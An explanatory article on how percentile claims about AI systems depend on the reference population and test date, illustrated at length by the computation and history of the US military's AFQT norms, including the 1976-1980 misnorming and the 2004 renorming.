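# Percentile scores and reference populations: what "top 30 percent" means for an AI system

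## What a percentile says and what it leaves out

A percentile shows where a test score ranks among other people's scores. Companies, researchers and journalists use percentiles to describe artificial intelligence (AI) systems, for example by saying that a system performs "in the top 30 percent" on a professional exam or does better than 99 percent of people on a set of puzzles. Percentiles are familiar from school reports and make a score on an unfamiliar test easy to grasp.

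Readers can't tell what "top 30 percent" means without knowing who the AI system was compared with and when those people took the test, because the same score can rank differently in different groups. Suppose a system answers 140 of 200 questions correctly on an accountancy exam. That score might beat 70 percent of the candidates who sat the exam this spring. It would almost certainly beat far more than 70 percent of adults in general, most of whom have never studied accountancy, and it might beat fewer than 70 percent of next spring's candidates if their teaching improves.

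### The definition

Let R be the *reference population*, the group of people whose scores supply the comparison, and let t be the date at which they took the test. Let F(s) be the share of R, measured at t, that scored at or below a score s. The percentile of s is then

P = 100 × F(s)

and the share of the group that did better is 100 − P percent. The 70th percentile is therefore roughly the "top 30 percent". R and t both sit inside F, and neither shows in the number that comes out, so people who repeat the number easily lose them.

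"At or below" is only one of the counting rules in use. According to the *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from ETS, a large US test maker, the most common rule counts everyone with a lower score plus half of those with the same score. The *Assessment Glossary* from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), a US professional body, defines the percentile rank by the lower scores alone. The choice matters most in small groups. *Norms and Standardized Scores*, a set of university course slides, includes a table of 52 people, of whom 35 scored below 31 and three scored exactly 31. A score of 31 is at the 67th percentile if only the lower scores count, the 70th with half the ties, and the 73rd under "at or below", so whether it is in the top 30 percent depends on the rule. If those 52 people are a random sample of a larger population, chance also adds a standard error of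 about 6 points to a percentile near 70.

### Norms, question sets and fixed standards

Test makers rarely recompute F for each person. They usually give the test once to a sample of the reference population and publish the results as *norms*, a table that converts scores to percentiles. Suppose a publisher tests a sample of ten-year-olds in 2026 and finds that 60 percent of them get 22 words or fewer right on a vocabulary test. The norms then put a score of 22 at the 60th percentile, even for a ten-year-old who takes the test in 2031. Her percentile compares her with children who were ten in 2026, not with other ten-year-olds in 2031.

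If ten-year-olds' vocabulary has grown in the meantime, the table no longer describes them. This is called *norm drift*, a change in people's performance after the test maker has set the norms. Growth charts show how large such a shift can be. US doctors compare a child's body mass index (weight in relation to height) with charts that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued in 2000, and CDC counts a child as obese in its statistics at or above the charts' 95th percentile. About 5 percent of children should be in that range. But the charts use data from 1963 to 1980, according to CDC's *Background* to a later, extended set of charts, and nearly 20 percent of US children and adolescents are now at or above the 95th percentile.

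*Renorming* means replacing the norms with a table from a newer or different reference population. If the CDC drew new charts from today's children, the share at or above the 95th percentile would return to 5 percent, even though no child's weight had changed. That would be a poor idea for a health chart, because the old 95th percentile serves as a fixed threshold that makes the rise in obesity visible. Old norms mislead only when someone reads them as a description of people today.

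*Equating* adjusts scores for differences in question difficulty. Most large exams use a new set of questions, called a form, at each sitting. A teaching module from NCME (2025) gives the example of a 40-question test on which the mean score rises from 27 one year to 30 the next. The second group may be more able or the second form may be easier, and the means alone don't show which. One remedy in the ETS glossary is an anchor test, a set of questions that both groups answer. If the two groups do equally well on the anchor, the new form was easier by about three questions, and the test maker adjusts for it. If the later group does better on the anchor too, at least part of the gain is real. Good equating makes scores comparable across forms, but it does not update the norms. If a population has really improved, its equated scores will rise while the old norms table stays the same.

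Many published percentiles compare people only with others who took part, rather than with a sample of a whole population. When a runner finishes ahead of 70 percent of the field in a city marathon, the comparison includes only people who trained and entered, a group very different from the city's population. On an exam, this kind of figure is a *test-taker percentile*. NCME calls such figures "user norms" and distinguishes them from norms proper because the people behind them do not represent a well-defined population.

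AI researchers have used test-taker percentiles for more than twenty years. *Learning Analogies and Semantic Relations* placed a statistical method for solving word analogies at the 29th percentile, give or take 3, on the verbal part of the SAT, the US college entrance test. The paper specifies both the comparison group, college-bound high-school seniors, and the year of the College Board figures, 2002. The weak point is the conversion to the official SAT scale. The 374 questions came from preparation websites, guidebooks and a book of past exams, and the conversion is valid only if they were about as hard as those on a real SAT.

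All these scores are *norm-referenced*, meaning they report standing relative to other people. A driving test is *criterion-referenced*, meaning the examiner passes everyone who reaches a fixed standard. The lowest passing mark is the *cut score*, and if every candidate in a given week reaches it, they all pass. But about 30 percent of the reference population must lie above the 70th percentile, however well or badly they all perform, so a percentile doesn't show whether a performance is good. Burden (2024) makes a related argument in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, that an AI system that gets 80 percent of a test right is probably better than one that gets 50 percent, but neither may be much good if the questions were trivially easy.

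A percentage score can look like a percentile. *A Definition of AGI (2025)* proposes a score from 0 to 100 percent for progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), where 100 percent represents the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A system that scores 70 percent has earned 70 of the 100 points toward that fixed standard, which doesn't mean it outperformed 70 percent of people.

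### What an improving population does to a percentile

The size of the effect is easy to work out if scores in R follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. Call the mean μ and the standard deviation σ; σ measures spread, and about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the mean. A score s lies

z = (s − μ) / σ

standard deviations above the mean, and its percentile is 100 × Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve at or below z. For the 70th percentile, z is 0.52.

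In a normal distribution, a score at the 70th percentile lies about 0.52 standard deviations above the mean. If the population improves by 0.3 standard deviations (4.5 points on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15) and the spread stays the same, that score lies only 0.52 − 0.30 = 0.22 standard deviations above the new mean, at about the 59th percentile. The test-taker has moved from the top 30 percent to about the top 41 percent with the same score.

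At the 99th percentile, the same improvement lowers z from 2.33 to 2.03. The percentile falls only to about 98, but the share of people who score higher roughly doubles, from 1 percent to 2.1 percent.

| Percentile on the old norms | Percentile after a 0.3σ improvement | People above, per 1,000, before | People above, per 1,000, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 38th | 500 | 618 |
| 70th | 59th | 300 | 411 |
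| 90th | 84th | 100 | 163 |
| 99th | 98th | 10 | 21 |

When norms are outdated, the loss in percentile points is largest near the middle, where scores bunch together and a small shift passes many people. But the number of people ahead changes by the largest proportion at the top, so counting the people above a score is the better way to measure how outdated norms affect a claim about the very top.

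The same bunching makes percentile points unequal in size. ETS warns that the gap between the 90th and 95th percentiles nearly always represents a larger difference in performance than the gap between the 45th and 55th. On a bell curve, the first gap is 0.36 standard deviations and the second is 0.25, although the second spans twice as many percentile points. Averaging percentiles can mislead for the same reason. A system at the 50th percentile on one test and the 99th on another has an average percentile of 74.5, but averaging its two positions on the bell curve puts it at about the 88th.

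### The wrong group and the wrong date

A percentile can mislead because of its reference group, R, or its date, t. In a *reference-class error*, the norms describe a different group of people from the one the reader has in mind. In *norm drift*, the norms describe the right kind of people, but such people perform differently now.

The choice of reference population can change a percentile substantially. Suppose exam candidates score on average one standard deviation above the general adult population, with the same spread. A score at the 70th percentile of candidates is then 1.52 standard deviations above the adult mean, or at about the 94th percentile of adults. "Top 30 percent" and "top 6 percent" both correctly describe that score, but a writer misleads readers by giving one figure when they will take it for the other. Critics made this charge about the percentile reported for OpenAI's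 GPT-4 on the US bar exam.

Sometimes the group is so wide that it is hard to say what the norms could be. In July 2026 the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reported that versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored 136 on an IQ-style test, under a headline calling the model smarter than 99 percent of humans (*GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明*, 2026). The test was a private set of questions from the website Tracking AI. The article bases the 99 percent on its statement that only about 1 percent of people have an IQ of 130 or more. On the usual scale that share is nearer 2.3 percent, but fewer than 1 percent exceed 136, so the figure is about right for the reported score. The bigger problem is the word "humans", because an IQ scale gets its mean and spread from the particular people its makers tested, and no test maker has tested a sample of all humanity. For the 99 percent to have a meaning, it would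 have to refer to a named sample that took these questions, or questions equated to them, at a known date.

Proposals for grading progress in AI also use different reference populations, even within one company. Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework compares AI systems with skilled adults. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces its thresholds, which call a system "competent" at the 50th percentile of that group, "expert" at the 90th and "virtuoso" at the 99th. Three years after the framework, the company's researchers chose a broader group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the same tasks to the AI system and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The adults' results would form a *human baseline*, and the system's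 place would be the percentage of the sample it outperforms.

When a skill is rare, a system's percentile among skilled adults can be very different from its percentile in a representative sample of adults. Most adults have never written a computer program, so a system that can write a short working one would rank high in a representative sample but might come last among skilled programmers. Skilled adults are the natural comparison for judging whether a system could do a job, while a broad sample is better for judging whether it has the range of abilities that people ordinarily have. Burnell and colleagues caution that even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten of their cognitive faculties would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human ability.

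New data from the same kind of people corrects norm drift but not a reference-class error. US professional standards for testing address both problems. As quoted in the slides of *Norms and Standardized Scores*, they call for norms that refer to "clearly described populations", including the people users will ordinarily want to compare their own examinees with, and for reports on norming studies to give the dates of testing, sampling procedures and participation rates. The slides condense this to recency, representativeness and relevance. Recency guards against drift. The other two concern the group, since the sample should match the population it stands for and that population should be the one users want to compare against.

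The US military's enlistment and job-placement test, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), is a human case in which both the reference group and its test date are on record. The test's verbal and mathematics parts yield a percentile called the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT) score. According to ASVAB's official website, the reference group is a national sample of people aged 18 to 23 who took the test in 1997. Until July 2004, the norms dated from 1980. *Officials update enlistment test norms* (U.S. Air Force, 2004) reports that the Defense Department replaced them because they no longer accurately reflected the aptitude of the country's youth.

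## How an AFQT percentile is computed

Only four of the ASVAB's ten tests count toward the AFQT: Arithmetic Reasoning (AR), which consists of word problems; Mathematics Knowledge (MK); Word Knowledge (WK); and Paragraph Comprehension (PC). The other six cover subjects such as electronics and car repair, and the services use them when assigning recruits to jobs. *Development and Evaluation of the 1997 ASVAB Score Scale* (Segall, 2004), published for the Defense Department, gives the whole calculation, including the table that converts a total into a percentile, so anyone with a test-taker's ability estimates can redo it by hand.

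### From answers to standard scores

Nearly all applicants take the ASVAB on a computer, in a version that adapts to their answers. Everyone starts each test with a question of similar difficulty. After each answer, the program revises its estimate of the person's ability and picks the next question to match, as the National Longitudinal Surveys' *Appendix 10* explains. Each test ends after 10 or 15 questions.

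Two people may therefore answer quite different questions, so counting right answers would not compare them fairly. The program relies on a model of how likely a person of a given ability is to answer each question correctly. In the Defense Manpower Data Center's *ASVAB Technical Bulletin No. 4* (2009), the model is

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−1.7a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a measures how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers, and c is roughly the chance of guessing right. Take a question with a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.2. A person with θ = 0.5 has a 60 percent chance of getting it right. At θ = 1.5 the chance is about 88 percent, and at θ = −0.5 it is about 32 percent. Working backward from the pattern of right and wrong answers, the program finds the most probable θ. It also starts from an assumption about how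 ability is spread, which pulls imprecise estimates toward the average.

The units of θ are arbitrary, so Segall converted them to *standard scores* using the 1997 sample:

S = 50 + 10 × (θ − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the sample's mean and standard deviation on that test, so the sample's scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. For AR, μ is 0.142 and σ is 0.867, so an applicant with an estimate of 0.49 gets 54.01, which rounds to 54. For MK, μ is 0.374 and σ is 0.997, and an estimate of 0.87 gives a rounded score of 55.

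The two verbal tests share one standard score, VE:

VE = 7.23 × θ(WK) + 5.01 × θ(PC) + 46.90

PC gets the smaller weight because it is less reliable than WK. If the same applicant has estimates of 0.70 on WK and 0.80 on PC, VE is 55.97, which rounds to 56.

### From the total to the percentile

The next step adds the standard scores, counting the verbal one twice so that mathematics and verbal skills carry equal weight:

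total = AR + MK + 2VE

The applicant's total is 54 + 55 + 112 = 221. In the 1997 sample, 70.37 percent of young people had a total of 221 or less, which rounds to an AFQT score of 70. The remaining 29.63 percent scored higher, so this applicant is in the top 30 percent of the population the sample represents.

| Total | Percent of the 1997 sample at or below | AFQT score |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 9.91 | 10 |
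| 183 | 30.95 | 31 |
| 200 | 47.80 | 48 |
| 202 | 49.77 | 50 |
| 220 | 69.58 | 70 |
| 221 | 70.37 | 70 |
| 222 | 71.40 | 71 |
| 249 | 92.66 | 93 |

These rows from Segall's conversion table are based on counts of people and don't assume a bell curve. Someone who scores exactly the 1997 average on every part (50, 50 and 50) has a total of 200 and an AFQT score of 48 rather than 50, because the median total is slightly higher than the mean.

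Scores bunch near the middle here too, so going from 200 to 210 raises the AFQT score from 48 to 59, while going from 125 to 135 raises it only from 4 to 5.

Reported scores run from 1 to 99, so a result that rounds to 0 becomes 1 and a result that rounds to 100 becomes 99. Every total of 269 or more gets a 99, and about 1.5 percent of the sample scored that high. Somebody who beats 99 percent of young people therefore gets the same AFQT score as somebody who beats 99.99 percent.

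### The young people behind the table

The sample comes from the Profile of American Youth 1997, a study by the Departments of Defense and Labor, and consists of about 6,000 people who were 18 to 23 on June 1, 1997. The researchers sampled housing units rather than schools or recruiting offices, and every housing unit in the 50 states and the District of Columbia had some chance of selection. They started with more than 90,000 units. According to the ASVAB Testing Program, interviewers screened about 75,000 households for people of the right age and offered the people they selected $75 to take the computerized test at a commercial testing center.

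It was hard to persuade people to take the test. *Department of Defense Content Panel Report* (Hellerstein, Altonji and colleagues, 2022) describes a pretest that offered $25, $60 or $75. Even at $75, only 62 percent took part, against a target of 90 percent, and a second experiment found that $100 worked no better. In the study itself, 77 percent of the intended sample of eligible 18-to-23-year-olds completed the test.

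A simple count of the people who did turn up would also have given the wrong percentiles, because the study deliberately oversampled Black and Hispanic youths to get enough data on each group. Case weights correct for this. Suppose a group makes up 15 percent of the population but 25 percent of the sample. Each member then gets a weight of 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6, and everyone else gets 0.85 / 0.75 = 1.13. The share at or below a score s becomes

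F(s) = (sum of the weights of people scoring s or less) / (sum of all the weights)

The Defense Manpower Data Center's *ASVAB Norms for the Career Exploration Program* (2004) lists six stages in calculating the real weights. The first stage is based on each person's chance of selection. Later stages adjust for households that did not answer the screening interview and for people who did not take the test. In the last stage, Thomas MaCurdy and Edward Vytlacil of Stanford University matched the sample to Census Bureau survey figures on sex, race and ethnicity, age, and education.

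Adjusting for non-response assumes that people who were sampled but didn't take the test would have scored about the same as participants with similar characteristics. If they would have scored lower, the norms are too demanding and a given performance gets too low a percentile. Weighting can't rule this out, because nobody knows how they would have scored.

### Early doubts about the sample

William Sims and Catherine Hiatt, analysts at the research organization CNA, examined the data before the Stanford weights existed. In 1999 they warned that many people were missing from both the top and the bottom of the ability range. In *Follow-on Analysis of PAY 97 Test Scores* (2001), they judged the first sets of weights "not satisfactory". One set left out education, so people with 16 years of schooling made up 11.8 percent of the weighted sample instead of the target of 6.8 percent. Another set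 included education but not age, and 23-year-olds made up 12.7 percent instead of 16.0 percent.

The choice of weights changed the mean AFQT score. On the 1980 score scale, the mean was 54.7 without weights in the main cross-sectional part of the sample and 53.1 with the weights that ignored education. Sims and Hiatt's best estimate, after correcting for education, was 51.4.

Sims and Hiatt's later paper, *On the Representativeness of Norming Samples for Aptitude Tests* (2003), explains why schooling mattered so much. It used the 1980 sample to identify the characteristics a norming sample has to match. Among 18-to-23-year-olds, age, race and ethnicity, and sex together accounted for about 17 percent of the variance in AFQT scores. The person's own education added another 25 percentage points and the mother's education about 4. Whether the person lived in a city added practically nothing.

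The final weights include both age and education, which addresses the most serious complaint. They do not include the mother's education, which was missing for a nonrandom third of the sample in 2001. Sims and Hiatt calculated that adjusting for it would move the mean by only about 0.1 points, but they cautioned that the error in the shape of the distribution could be larger. This matters because a percentile depends on the distribution's shape, not just its mean.

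Some evidence from outside the study is also reassuring. Sims and Hiatt had used trends in a separate national test of 17-year-olds' reading and mathematics to predict a mean of 51.8 on the 1980 scale. Segall got 52.3 with the Stanford weights.

Chance error remains. Sampling people in geographic clusters and oversampling some groups both make a sample less informative than its size suggests. Sims and Hiatt estimated that their 6,134 cases were worth about 1,351 in a simple random sample. On that estimate, the standard error of a percentile near 70 is

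100 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,351) ≈ 1.2 points

An AFQT score of 70 could easily correspond to the 68th or 72nd percentile of all young Americans in 1997. This error comes from the norms alone and does not include any luck the applicant had on the day. Percentiles based on most other human comparison groups are far less precise.

The sample's members are also now in their late forties and early fifties, and the Defense Department still uses their results. The department's Office of People Analytics defends this in *Appropriate Use of Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB) Scores* (2020), citing recent evaluations that found the 1997 group still representative of "the current ASVAB population". The expert panel of Hellerstein and colleagues, which included Segall, was less comfortable with the old norms and put new national samples at the top of the department's needs.

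### How new versions of the test use the old table

Everyone in the 1997 sample took the same version of the ASVAB, Form 04D. Applicants take other forms, so their ability estimates must be equated to Form 04D before the conversion table applies.

Segall did this with applicants whom the testing program had assigned to forms at random. In one study, 7,496 people took Form 03D and 7,752 took Form 04D. Random assignment makes the two groups about equally able, so any sizable gap between their average estimates comes from the forms. On MK, the mean estimate was 0.361 on Form 03D and 0.477 on Form 04D. Segall's equating matched the means and the standard deviations:

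θ on the 04D scale = μ₀₄ + σ₀₄ × (θ on 03D − μ₀₃) / σ₀₃

An estimate of 0.361 on Form 03D is therefore equivalent to 0.477 on Form 04D, and both become a standard score of 51. The μ and σ in this formula come from the applicants who took each form, while those that define a standard score still come from the 1997 sample.

Equating needs only two groups that are comparable with each other, so it works even though applicants differ from young people in general.

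Segall used data from 286,649 applicants tested in 2001 to link two more computer forms to Form 03D, and through it to Form 04D. Data from another 12,187 applicants provided the link to the paper version. The share of applicants reaching a given AFQT score still typically differed by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points between pairs of computer forms, and by 1.8 points between paper and computer. Segall considered the 1.8-point difference tolerable because earlier paper-to-computer equatings had differed by 2 to 3 points.

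### A score of 50 is not the average test-taker's score

An AFQT score of 50 is the median of the 1997 youth population, most of whom never applied to the military. People often mistake it for the median among those who take the test. The official wording has sometimes been misleading. Segall describes the percentile as the percentage of "applicants" at or below a score, although the formula beside that description uses the 1997 sample.

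Segall rescored the tests of 330,485 people who applied for active duty in 2002 and were taking the ASVAB for the first time. On the 1997 scale, 55.1 percent of them scored 50 or more, and the median score was about 53.

| AFQT score | Percent of 1997 youth at this score or higher | Percent of 2002 applicants at this score or higher | Percentile among 2002 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.6 | 96.4 | 4th |
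| 31 | 69.9 | 79.1 | 22nd |
| 50 | 51.1 | 55.1 | 46th |
| 70 | 31.4 | 29.7 | 73rd |
| 93 | 7.9 | 5.2 | 96th |

(The youth column is slightly above 50 percent at a score of 50 because it includes the people who scored exactly 50.)

Applicants are less likely than other young people to score very low or very high. Perhaps people who expect to fail don't apply and many of the strongest students go to college instead, but Segall's figures can't establish the reasons. The size and direction of the error therefore depend on the score. An AFQT score of 31 equals or exceeds the scores of 31 percent of young people but only 22 percent of applicants, while a score of 70 ranks slightly higher among applicants than among young people.

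Applicants' scores differ by service, with 51.5 percent of Navy applicants and 63.4 percent of Air Force applicants scoring 50 or more. Recruits' scores differ from applicants' because the services select recruits partly on this score. By law, nobody below the 10th percentile may join. Defense Department policy, as the Office of People Analytics describes it, sets a benchmark that 60 percent of each year's recruits should score 50 or more and allows no more than 4 percent to score in the 10-to-30 range. In a year that meets the benchmark, a recruit who scores 50 is at the median of the youth population but in the lower half of that year's recruits.

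### Separate norms for high school students

High schools also offer the ASVAB as part of a career guidance program. Comparing students as young as 15 with people as old as 23 would make most of the students look weak, so the 1997 project tested a second sample of about 4,700 students who expected to be in grades 10 to 12 that fall. The project used their results to set separate norms for each grade, with tables for boys, girls and both together. Norms for two-year college students came from 1,185 members of the older sample, according to CNA.

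One performance can therefore have many correct percentiles. The Defense Manpower Data Center's tables give these for a standard score of 50 in General Science:

| Reference population | Males | Females | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th grade | 63rd | 73rd | 68th |
| 11th grade | 52nd | 61st | 57th |
| 12th grade | 46th | 64th | 55th |
| Two-year college | 42nd | 60th | 51st |
| All youth aged 18 to 23 | – | – | 52nd |

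The same answers put a student at the 73rd percentile of tenth-grade girls and the 46th percentile of twelfth-grade boys. The AFQT score on a student's report, printed as "Military Entrance Score", compares the student with the 18-to-23-year-olds, while the report's other percentiles compare the student with others of the same grade and sex. A tenth-grader's AFQT score may therefore be well below her other percentiles just because it compares her with older people.

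The National Longitudinal Surveys also publish a mathematics and verbal percentile for a younger group tested in the same project, people born from 1980 to 1984. It closely resembles an AFQT score because it uses the same four tests and doubles the verbal part. But it ranks each person only against others born in the same three-month period, and the Defense Department neither produced nor endorsed it.

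## How the AFQT's reference population was replaced in 2004

The 1997 sample is the AFQT's third reference population. The Army introduced the test in 1950, and the other services followed in 1951. For more than three decades, the official norms were based on men who served in the Second World War.

| Reference population | Year of testing | Norms in use |
|---|---|---|
| Men mobilized for the Second World War | 1944 | 1950 to 1984, with interruptions |
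| National sample of young men and women | 1980 | October 1984 to June 2004 |
| National sample of young men and women | 1997 | July 1, 2004, to the present |

The wartime norms were 40 years old when the Defense Department stopped using them. An applicant who scored 50 in 1983 had matched the median of men a generation older.

The switch in 1984 changed scores little. *The "Misnorming" of the U.S. Military's Entrance Examination* (Angrist, 1993) notes that the wartime and 1980 scales were similar once the Defense Department had corrected the wartime one. The correction was needed because a mistake had inflated recruits' percentiles for almost five years.

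### The misnorming of 1976 to 1980

From 1973 to 1975 each service used its own entrance tests and norms. In January 1976 they all adopted forms 5, 6 and 7 of the ASVAB, and the Defense Department needed a table to convert scores on these forms into percentiles of the wartime population.

Nobody could test the men of 1944 again. The usual solution is *equipercentile equating*, in which one group takes both the new test and an old one that already has norms. If 30 percent of the group score 40 or less on the new test, and 30 percent score 55 or less on the old one, a 40 on the new test gets the percentile that the old test's norms assign to a 55.

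In 1976 the Defense Department used what Angrist calls ad hoc procedures to link the test to two older ones. It used Navy and Air Force recruits for one link and low-scoring applicants for the other. The resulting table inflated scores, giving applicants higher percentiles than people of the same ability had received before.

The first signs of scoring errors appeared in April 1976. A revised table that September lowered scores in the upper and middle ranges, but the worst errors were at the bottom, where the services decide whom to turn away. The Center for Naval Analyses (now CNA) showed in January 1979 that the revision had only partly fixed the errors, and in May it reported major errors at low scores. Further studies confirmed this, and ETS helped build a corrected table by giving the new forms and a Vietnam-era AFQT to high school students. Maier and Grafton (1981), in *Scaling Armed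 Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB) Form 8AX*, tied the next generation of forms back to the wartime population, and the services began using those forms in October 1980.

Because of the error, the military accepted many men who would not have qualified under the traditional standards. Angrist cites a 1988 estimate by Mark Eitelberg that such men were 25.6 percent of all male recruits from 1976 to 1980. Among Black male recruits, the share was 41 percent.

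To measure how the error affected recruitment, Angrist linked application records to enlistment records for 1976 to 1982 and used the corrected table to find the true scores of nearly a million male applicants. White applicants with true scores from 10 to 30 were 37 percentage points more likely to meet the basic entry standard in 1977 than in 1982, and 22 points more likely to enlist, after allowing for changes that also affected high scorers. For nonwhite applicants, the differences were 21 and 20 points. Some men with true scores below 10, whom Congress had barred since 1951, also enlisted.

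The corrected scores also changed the record of the force's quality. According to CNA's *AFQT*, a chapter on recruits' scores up to 2001, only 34 percent of fiscal year 1977 recruits had scored in the top half, and a third of those who joined in 1979 had scored from 10 to 30. By 1992, 75 percent of recruits were in the top half. Correcting the table can't explain all of that improvement, since Angrist also credits new legal limits, a poor civilian job market and better veterans' benefits.

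The misnorming came from an error in equating, the step that linked the new questions to the old reference population. It was not norm drift, because the reference population stayed the same on paper and the applicants' ability had not changed. A percentile can therefore be wrong even when its reference group and date are exactly the ones the reader wants. The percentile that researchers gave the word-analogy program among SAT takers could have been wrong in the same way.

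Smaller problems with the equating continued after 1980. The AFQT of that period included half the score on Numerical Operations, a speed test of simple arithmetic. In *Evaluating the Appropriateness of the Numerical Operations and Math Knowledge Subtests* (1986), Maier and Hiatt reported that this subtest had repeatedly caused trouble in calibrating the AFQT. Numerical Operations no longer counts toward the AFQT score.

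### What had changed by 1997

By the late 1990s the equating was sound, but the reference population was still the young people of 1980. To find out how much young people's scores had changed since then, Segall put the 1997 sample's results on the 1980 scale. The 1980 sample had taken a paper test and the 1997 sample a computerized one, so he linked the two with data from 15,506 military applicants whom the testing program had randomly assigned to one version or the other.

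On the 1980 scale each test had a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 among the youth of 1980. The means for the youth of 1997 were:

| Test | 1997 mean on the 1980 scale |
|---|---|
| Mathematics Knowledge | 51.6 |
| Word Knowledge | 51.0 |
| Arithmetic Reasoning | 49.9 |
| Paragraph Comprehension | 49.8 |
| General Science | 49.8 |
| Mechanical Comprehension | 48.4 |
| Auto and Shop Information | 47.4 |
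| Electronics Information | 47.2 |

Young people knew more high school mathematics and more words than their predecessors, but less about cars, tools and electronics. They were no better at arithmetic word problems. The largest change was in electronics, at a little over a quarter of a standard deviation.

Because the AFQT draws only on the mathematics and verbal tests, its mean rose from 50.4 in the 1980 sample to 52.3 in the 1997 sample. Its standard deviation fell from 28.9 to 27.3. The military sorts AFQT scores into categories, which show where in the distribution scores changed.

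| Category | AFQT scores | Percent of 1980 sample | Percent of 1997 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 93–99 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| II | 65–92 | 28.2 | 29.1 |
| IIIA | 50–64 | 15.3 | 16.9 |
| IIIB | 31–49 | 18.3 | 21.1 |
| IVA | 21–30 | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| IVB | 16–20 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| IVC | 10–15 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| V | 1–9 | 9.3 | 5.8 |

Most of the change was at the bottom, where the share scoring below 16 fell from 15.1 to 10.0 percent. The middle categories grew, and the share scoring 65 or more barely changed, from 36.1 to 36.7 percent.

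The share of young people scoring in Category V, the lowest category, fell by 3.5 percentage points between 1980 and 1997, to 5.8 percent. That fall is too large to be a sampling accident. If the 1997 sample was worth about 1,351 independent cases, as Sims and Hiatt estimated, the standard error of the 5.8 percent is about 0.6 points. The rise in the mean score is less certain. It was 1.9 points, with a standard error of about 0.7 from the 1997 sample alone, before adding the error in the 1980 sample and in the link between the paper and computer tests.

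### Where "top 30 percent" stayed the same

The improvement was uneven, so no single correction converts every old AFQT score to a new one. Segall scored the 330,485 first-time applicants of 2002 on both scales and matched each old score with the new score that the most similar share of applicants reached. For example, 84.27 percent scored 31 or more on the 1980 scale, and the closest share on the 1997 scale was the 83.66 percent who scored 26 or more, so an old 31 is equivalent to a new 26.

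The last column of the next table shows what the new scores would have been if everyone had improved equally. The calculation assumes a bell curve and an improvement of 0.147 standard deviations, which is just enough to lower a score of 31 to 26.

| Score on the 1980 scale | Equivalent on the 1997 scale | Equivalent if everyone had improved equally |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 21 | 15 | 17 |
| 31 | 26 | 26 |
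| 50 | 47 | 44 |
| 65 | 64 | 59 |
| 70 | 70 | 65 |
| 93 | 93 | 91 |

An AFQT score of 70 on the 1980 scale was still a 70 on the 1997 scale. Of the 2002 applicants, 29.37 percent scored at least 70 on the 1980 scale and 29.67 percent did on the 1997 scale. A performance that put someone in the top 30 percent of young Americans in 1980 also put them in the top 30 percent in 1997, to within about a point, since a 71 on the 1997 scale is equivalent to a 72 on the 1980 scale.

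In 2003, the 1980 norms would thus have described the youth of 1997 accurately at a score of 70 but overstated a score of 31 by about five points. The age of the norms alone would not have revealed this, and neither would the change in the mean, because the bell-curve calculation predicts a clear fall at 70 that did not happen. Only testing a new sample could show which percentiles were out of date.

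The pairing of old and new scores relies on data from applicants, who differ from young people in general, but the category table supports it. In the 1997 sample, 25.3 percent scored below 31 on the old scale, 46.4 percent below 50, 63.3 percent below 65 and 92.4 percent below 93. Those shares fit new scores of 26, 47, 64 and 93 for the same four old scores.

About 2.1 percent of the 2002 applicants, or nearly 7,000 people, got the top score of 99 on the old scale. Only 0.6 percent, or about 2,000, did on the new scale, where an old 99 is equivalent to a 97. But the share scoring 93 or more was 5.2 percent on both scales. The change among the highest scorers may therefore have more to do with how finely each scale separates them than with any change in young people's ability.

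The new reference population raised some of the scores used to assign recruits to jobs and lowered others. The Air Force reports its mechanical and administrative scores as percentiles of the youth population. When Segall rescored the same Air Force applicants' answers on the 1997 scale, their mean mechanical score rose from 53.4 to 56.6 and their mean administrative score fell from 62.7 to 58.8. The mechanical score rose because the new comparison group knew less about mechanical work, and the administrative score fell because the new group was stronger in mathematics and vocabulary.

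### Nominal and predictive standards

Anyone who sets a rule using a percentile has to reconsider it when the norms change. Before 2004, a service might have required an AFQT score of at least 31 and aimed for 60 percent of its recruits to score 50 or more. When the new norms changed the scale, the Defense Department had to decide whether to keep those numbers.

Segall distinguishes two meanings of "standard". A *nominal standard* is the printed number, such as the 31 or the 60 percent. A *predictive standard* is the performance the military can expect from people who meet the standard, in training, on the job, or in completing their term of service. A nominal standard has meaning only on a particular scale, so if the scale changes, a cut score lowered from 31 to 26 may still pass the same people.

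Segall set out four options, using a service with these two rules as his example:

| Option | Scale | Lowest qualifying score | Goal for recruits | Predictive standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1980 | 31 | 60 percent at 50 or more | Unchanged |
| B | 1997 | 26 | 60 percent at 47 or more | Unchanged |
| C | 1997 | 31 | 60 percent at 50 or more | Higher for entry and for the upper group |
| D | 1997 | 31 | A lower percentage at 50 or more | Higher for entry, unchanged for the upper group |

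Option A keeps the old scale. Option B changes the scale and adjusts the entry score and the goal to compensate. Option C changes the scale but adjusts neither, which makes both harder to meet. Option D changes the scale and keeps the entry score, but lowers the goal enough that it is no harder to reach than before. Segall did not specify how much lower the goal would have to be. Among the 2002 applicants, the share scoring 50 or more fell from 58.7 to 55.1 percent on the new scale, which suggests a reduction of about 4 percentage points.

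According to Hellerstein and colleagues, the Defense Department could have used the link between the old and new scales to adjust its cut scores and benchmarks, but chose not to. Its benchmark is still that 60 percent of recruits should score 50 or more, so the outcome corresponds to option C. Some applicants who would have qualified for enlistment or a bonus on the old scale no longer did.

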